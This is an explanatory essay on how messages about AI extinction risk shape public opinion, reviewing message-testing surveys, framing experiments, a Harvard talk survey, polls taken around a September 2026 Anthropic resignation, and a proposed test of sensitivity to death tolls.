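The best-known plain statement of the danger is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Trippenbach and colleagues use the title as an example of a message that grabs attention and then makes people defensive.

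One argument for speaking plainly about extinction is that people need to know about a danger before they will support measures against it. Someone worried about losing their job has a reason to want retraining or better unemployment benefits, but neither would make superintelligence safer. Another argument is honesty, since a researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone but talks only about jobs in public is hiding their main concern, and people may trust them less when they find out.

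The choice therefore depends on what people ask for, as well as on how many people a message persuades to act. Suppose a message about jobs gets 6 in 100 people to write to their representative, and a message about extinction gets 3. If a third of the letters about jobs and all the letters about extinction ask for rules that would reduce the risk of extinction, the message about jobs produces two such letters and the message about extinction produces three. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign about everyday harms could end with something as limited as age restrictions on chatbots.

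### Eighteen messages in competition

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four random messages each time. A message scored well if people often picked it as most compelling and rarely as least.

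Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did well and had the most consistent scores. Existential risk came last. The paper's summary says it was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages but doesn't show how well any of them works. If messages about jobs got 6 per cent of people to sign a petition, the ranking would be the same whether messages about extinction got 5 per cent or none. Everyone in the survey saw messages, so there is no baseline. People were also predicting their own behaviour, and the team's focus groups give a reason to doubt those predictions. Participants cared a lot about jobs, but they rarely linked the threat to their own job with political action and often thought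 it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about a theme. One message about a chatbot therapist did so badly that it pulled the mental health theme's score below zero, the point at which people pick messages as most and least compelling equally often. A better-written message might have changed the extinction theme's score just as much.

The explanation about avoiding death doesn't fit the results very well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but they did moderately well, ahead of messages about inequality and mental health. The difference may be that people can picture a weapon and know who might use it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

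Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a possible counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and affected public opinion. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for their psychological explanations in the case of AI.

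### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

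The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

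Only the two changes in the first row and the 0.18 in the second are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance and didn't appear again in June. In June, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

So a campaign that warns about extinction probably won't make its readers care less about deepfakes. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi argues that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". But the experiments can't show what happens in a parliament or a newsroom, where time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open how warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators'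 attention.

The effects were also small. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is about the same as a little over a quarter of readers moving up by one point. The researchers also invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main article covers only the ratings of AI's risks and benefits.

### Longer messages

A full article can change people's views more than a few headlines can. In a University of Oxford experiment, 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one about efforts to prevent it, one that moved from fear to hope, or no article. The frightening article produced the largest increases in people's estimates of the risk and in their support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Nine per cent of its readers gave the risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 per cent of people who read no article.

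All three articles increased support for a federal agency to oversee AI, with no significant differences between them. The hopeful article seemed to work partly by convincing people that regulation would be effective, which fits the idea that people hold back when action seems futile. People also found the frightening article less credible. Readers of both the frightening and the hopeful article were slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or talk about the risks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people were avoiding the topic of death. There was only one article of each kind, so something other than tone could explain the results.

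Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example as "thinking", changes people's opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave 100 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. They analysed responses from the 97 who passed a reading test.

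These readers became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't, and the data on safety testing were 37 times as likely (these ratios are called Bayes factors). The result for fear of losing control over AI, which is more closely related to extinction, was inconclusive.

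Some of the change in answers about safety testing may have come from the questions, because the researchers asked different ones before and after the reading. The result for AI's effect on society is more convincing because they asked the same question both times. For both topics, though, they compared readers only with their own earlier answers. Participants also earned $16.50 and had to pass a test on each article, so they probably read much more carefully than most people read the news.

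### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed it with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

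Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both before and after the event. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from ranges such as 40 to 60 per cent and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose by 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The event had the most effect on the 15 people who knew little about the topic beforehand. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

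People who attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* aren't typical of the public. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A 2023 national poll with the same wording found 70 per cent agreement among voters, and a 2024 survey found about 40 per cent among Harvard undergraduates. Soares was also both the speaker and an author of the study, so some people may have felt pressure to agree with what they had just heard, even though the survey was anonymous. Still, the event shows that a blunt message doesn't necessarily put off newcomers who are interested enough to attend.

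### Believing in the danger without putting it first

People can agree that something should be a global priority without choosing it over other problems. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a stricter test. The magazine polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of all voters polled named AI as one of their two top issues.

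Twenty-five per cent of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI among their top two issues. About 2 per cent thought it was likely and did put AI there, so only about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction was likely ranked AI that high. The rate among everyone else was about 5 or 6 per cent, and rounding could account for the difference. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether people made it a top issue.

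This is surprising even given the earlier study by Coleman and colleagues, in which the median American said the chance of extinction would need to be 30 per cent for it to be the top priority. Someone who calls extinction "likely" presumably puts it above 30 per cent. Either people don't follow the thresholds they give in surveys, or they use "likely" very loosely. Some may also have been thinking of the distant future.

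The phrase "Don't care" in the magazine's headline goes too far, because a voter can worry about AI and still name the cost of living and health care as their top two issues. Voters also have less reason to name AI if neither party seems likely to handle it better. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

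Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. He notes that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This supports the case for talking about jobs, but it doesn't show that worrying about jobs would make people worry about extinction.

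### A resignation in September 2026

Three months after that poll, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned over AI extinction risk from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He had previously worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He wrote on the social network X that neither company was acting responsibly and accused them of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reported that the post had 104 million views the next day.

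A reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems act as people intend), made the story much bigger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he backed Coxon and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control.

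Such estimates weren't new. Axios notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, had given a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which is a broader category than extinction. But the public was used to hearing about AI from product launches, and this time a safety researcher was agreeing with a colleague who had just quit in protest.

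Axios explained the reaction by asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. AI researchers can use 10 per cent to express great uncertainty about a new technology, but a passenger would take it as a reason to get off the plane.

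The comparison makes the probability easy to judge, because most people know that a one in ten risk would be intolerable on a plane. But it doesn't help them grasp the number of lives. A 10 per cent chance of losing a plane with 200 people on board means 20 expected deaths, while the same chance of extinction means 800 million. Someone who finds both risks unacceptable could react equally strongly to them. The comparison also suggests that Hubinger's figure is as well grounded as an engineer's, even though engineers can study many earlier flights and there is no earlier human extinction to study. The AI risk is also harder to justify, because people can't opt out of it as a passenger can by refusing to board.

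### What the polls asked

Pollsters soon measured public opinion, but they asked different questions. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, which the firm Public First conducted online from 13 to 15 September. Quinnipiac University published a poll on 30 September. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covers an earlier poll by Yahoo and YouGov from autumn 2025. The table compares these with The Argument's poll.

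| Report | Date of poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android Central | Autumn 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to "destroy humanity" | 53% |
| The Argument | May and June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026 | The risk is significant, or destruction is almost certain | 37% |
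| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | They are concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

The jump from 27 to 63 per cent does not measure the effect of Coxon's post, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could call that a moderate risk, say they are concerned and still deny that extinction is likely. Results can vary even when polls ask what is likely. Yahoo and YouGov's 2025 figure is about twice The Argument's, although The Argument's poll is more recent. Yahoo and YouGov also asked whether AI would become impossible to control, and 63 per cent said that was likely. People who had just agreed with that may have found it easier to agree that AI would destroy humanity. Another difference is that The Argument polled registered voters rather than all adults.

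Wording doesn't always affect answers this much. In 2023 YouGov asked people how concerned they were about AI ending humanity, but worried that it had led them towards an answer by first asking about pausing AI. It asked again without that introduction, listing AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and got almost identical results.

YouGov's later *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* allows a fairer comparison over time. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44 per cent. Three years of warnings and rapid progress in AI seem to have changed opinion only among liberals. The figures can't show how much of the rise came in September, but they suggest that the issue could become partisan.

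In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted to continue. Landymore (2026) adds in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 22 per cent saw very little or no risk to humanity. Although the companies issuing warnings of extinction were still building AI, only 26 per cent of respondents thought the warnings were marketing, and about half thought the AI leaders who gave them were sincere.

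### Did AI become a higher priority?

In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 per cent of respondents said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In late October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

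None of these answers required people to rank AI above other issues. In the October poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers, and most also rated the environment and economic growth as highly important. AI ranked low when people did compare issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), published the day before the November elections, reports that the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI in a survey by the same pollsters.

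This doesn't rule out an increase. The share of voters who named AI among their top two issues could have risen from 6 to 12 per cent and still been far below the share who named the cost of living. To measure the change, The Argument would have to repeat its question with the same wording and the same kind of sample. Until then, the evidence that September made AI a higher priority for people is much weaker than the evidence that it got their attention.

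### The number of lives

None of these experiments varied how many people AI might kill, so they don't show whether messages about AI extinction make people respond to the scale of the harm. Trippenbach and colleagues varied the theme, and the Oxford experiment varied the tone. A message that raises concern about extinction might raise concern just as much about a disaster that kills a thousand people.

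*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes the closest test, a study led by Tabi Ward of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants read one story about a harm such as deepfakes, facial recognition bias or chemical weapons designed with AI. One version of each story focused on a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the size of the problem. Both versions raised concern about AI, but the single-victim version raised it more, apparently because people found it more vivid.

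Ward's team suggests making extinction vivid too, though it has no real victims yet. Their most compelling story was about a fictional victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. But readers can't learn from a vivid story about one person whether the next attack would kill ten people or everyone. One reader objected in a reply to the post that raising concern is a good goal only if people also come to understand something true.

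Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment contains a more direct sign of insensitivity to scale. People rated how significant the impact of catastrophic risks and present harms would be if they occurred, and gave the two about the same rating even though they could compare them. The ten-point scale may explain part of this, because someone who gives misinformation a 9 can rate a catastrophe only one point higher. People may also have taken "significant" to mean how much an outcome would affect daily life rather than how many people it would harm.

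A proper test would vary the death toll and let people give answers with no upper limit. Researchers could tell people that an AI disaster has a 10 per cent chance of killing 8 million, 800 million or 8 billion people, then ask how much extra tax they would pay each year to halve that chance. Other participants would see a 1 per cent chance, to separate sensitivity to the death toll from sensitivity to probability.

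Self-interest would complicate the results, because a larger disaster is also more likely to kill the person answering. A disaster that killed 8 million people at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing that person, while one that killed all 8 billion would be certain to. Researchers could remove this problem for the two smaller disasters by setting them entirely in other countries, but they couldn't do so for extinction, which would kill everyone. If the natural logarithms of the answers had a standard deviation of 1.5, about 500 people per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.06 between 8 million and 800 million deaths.
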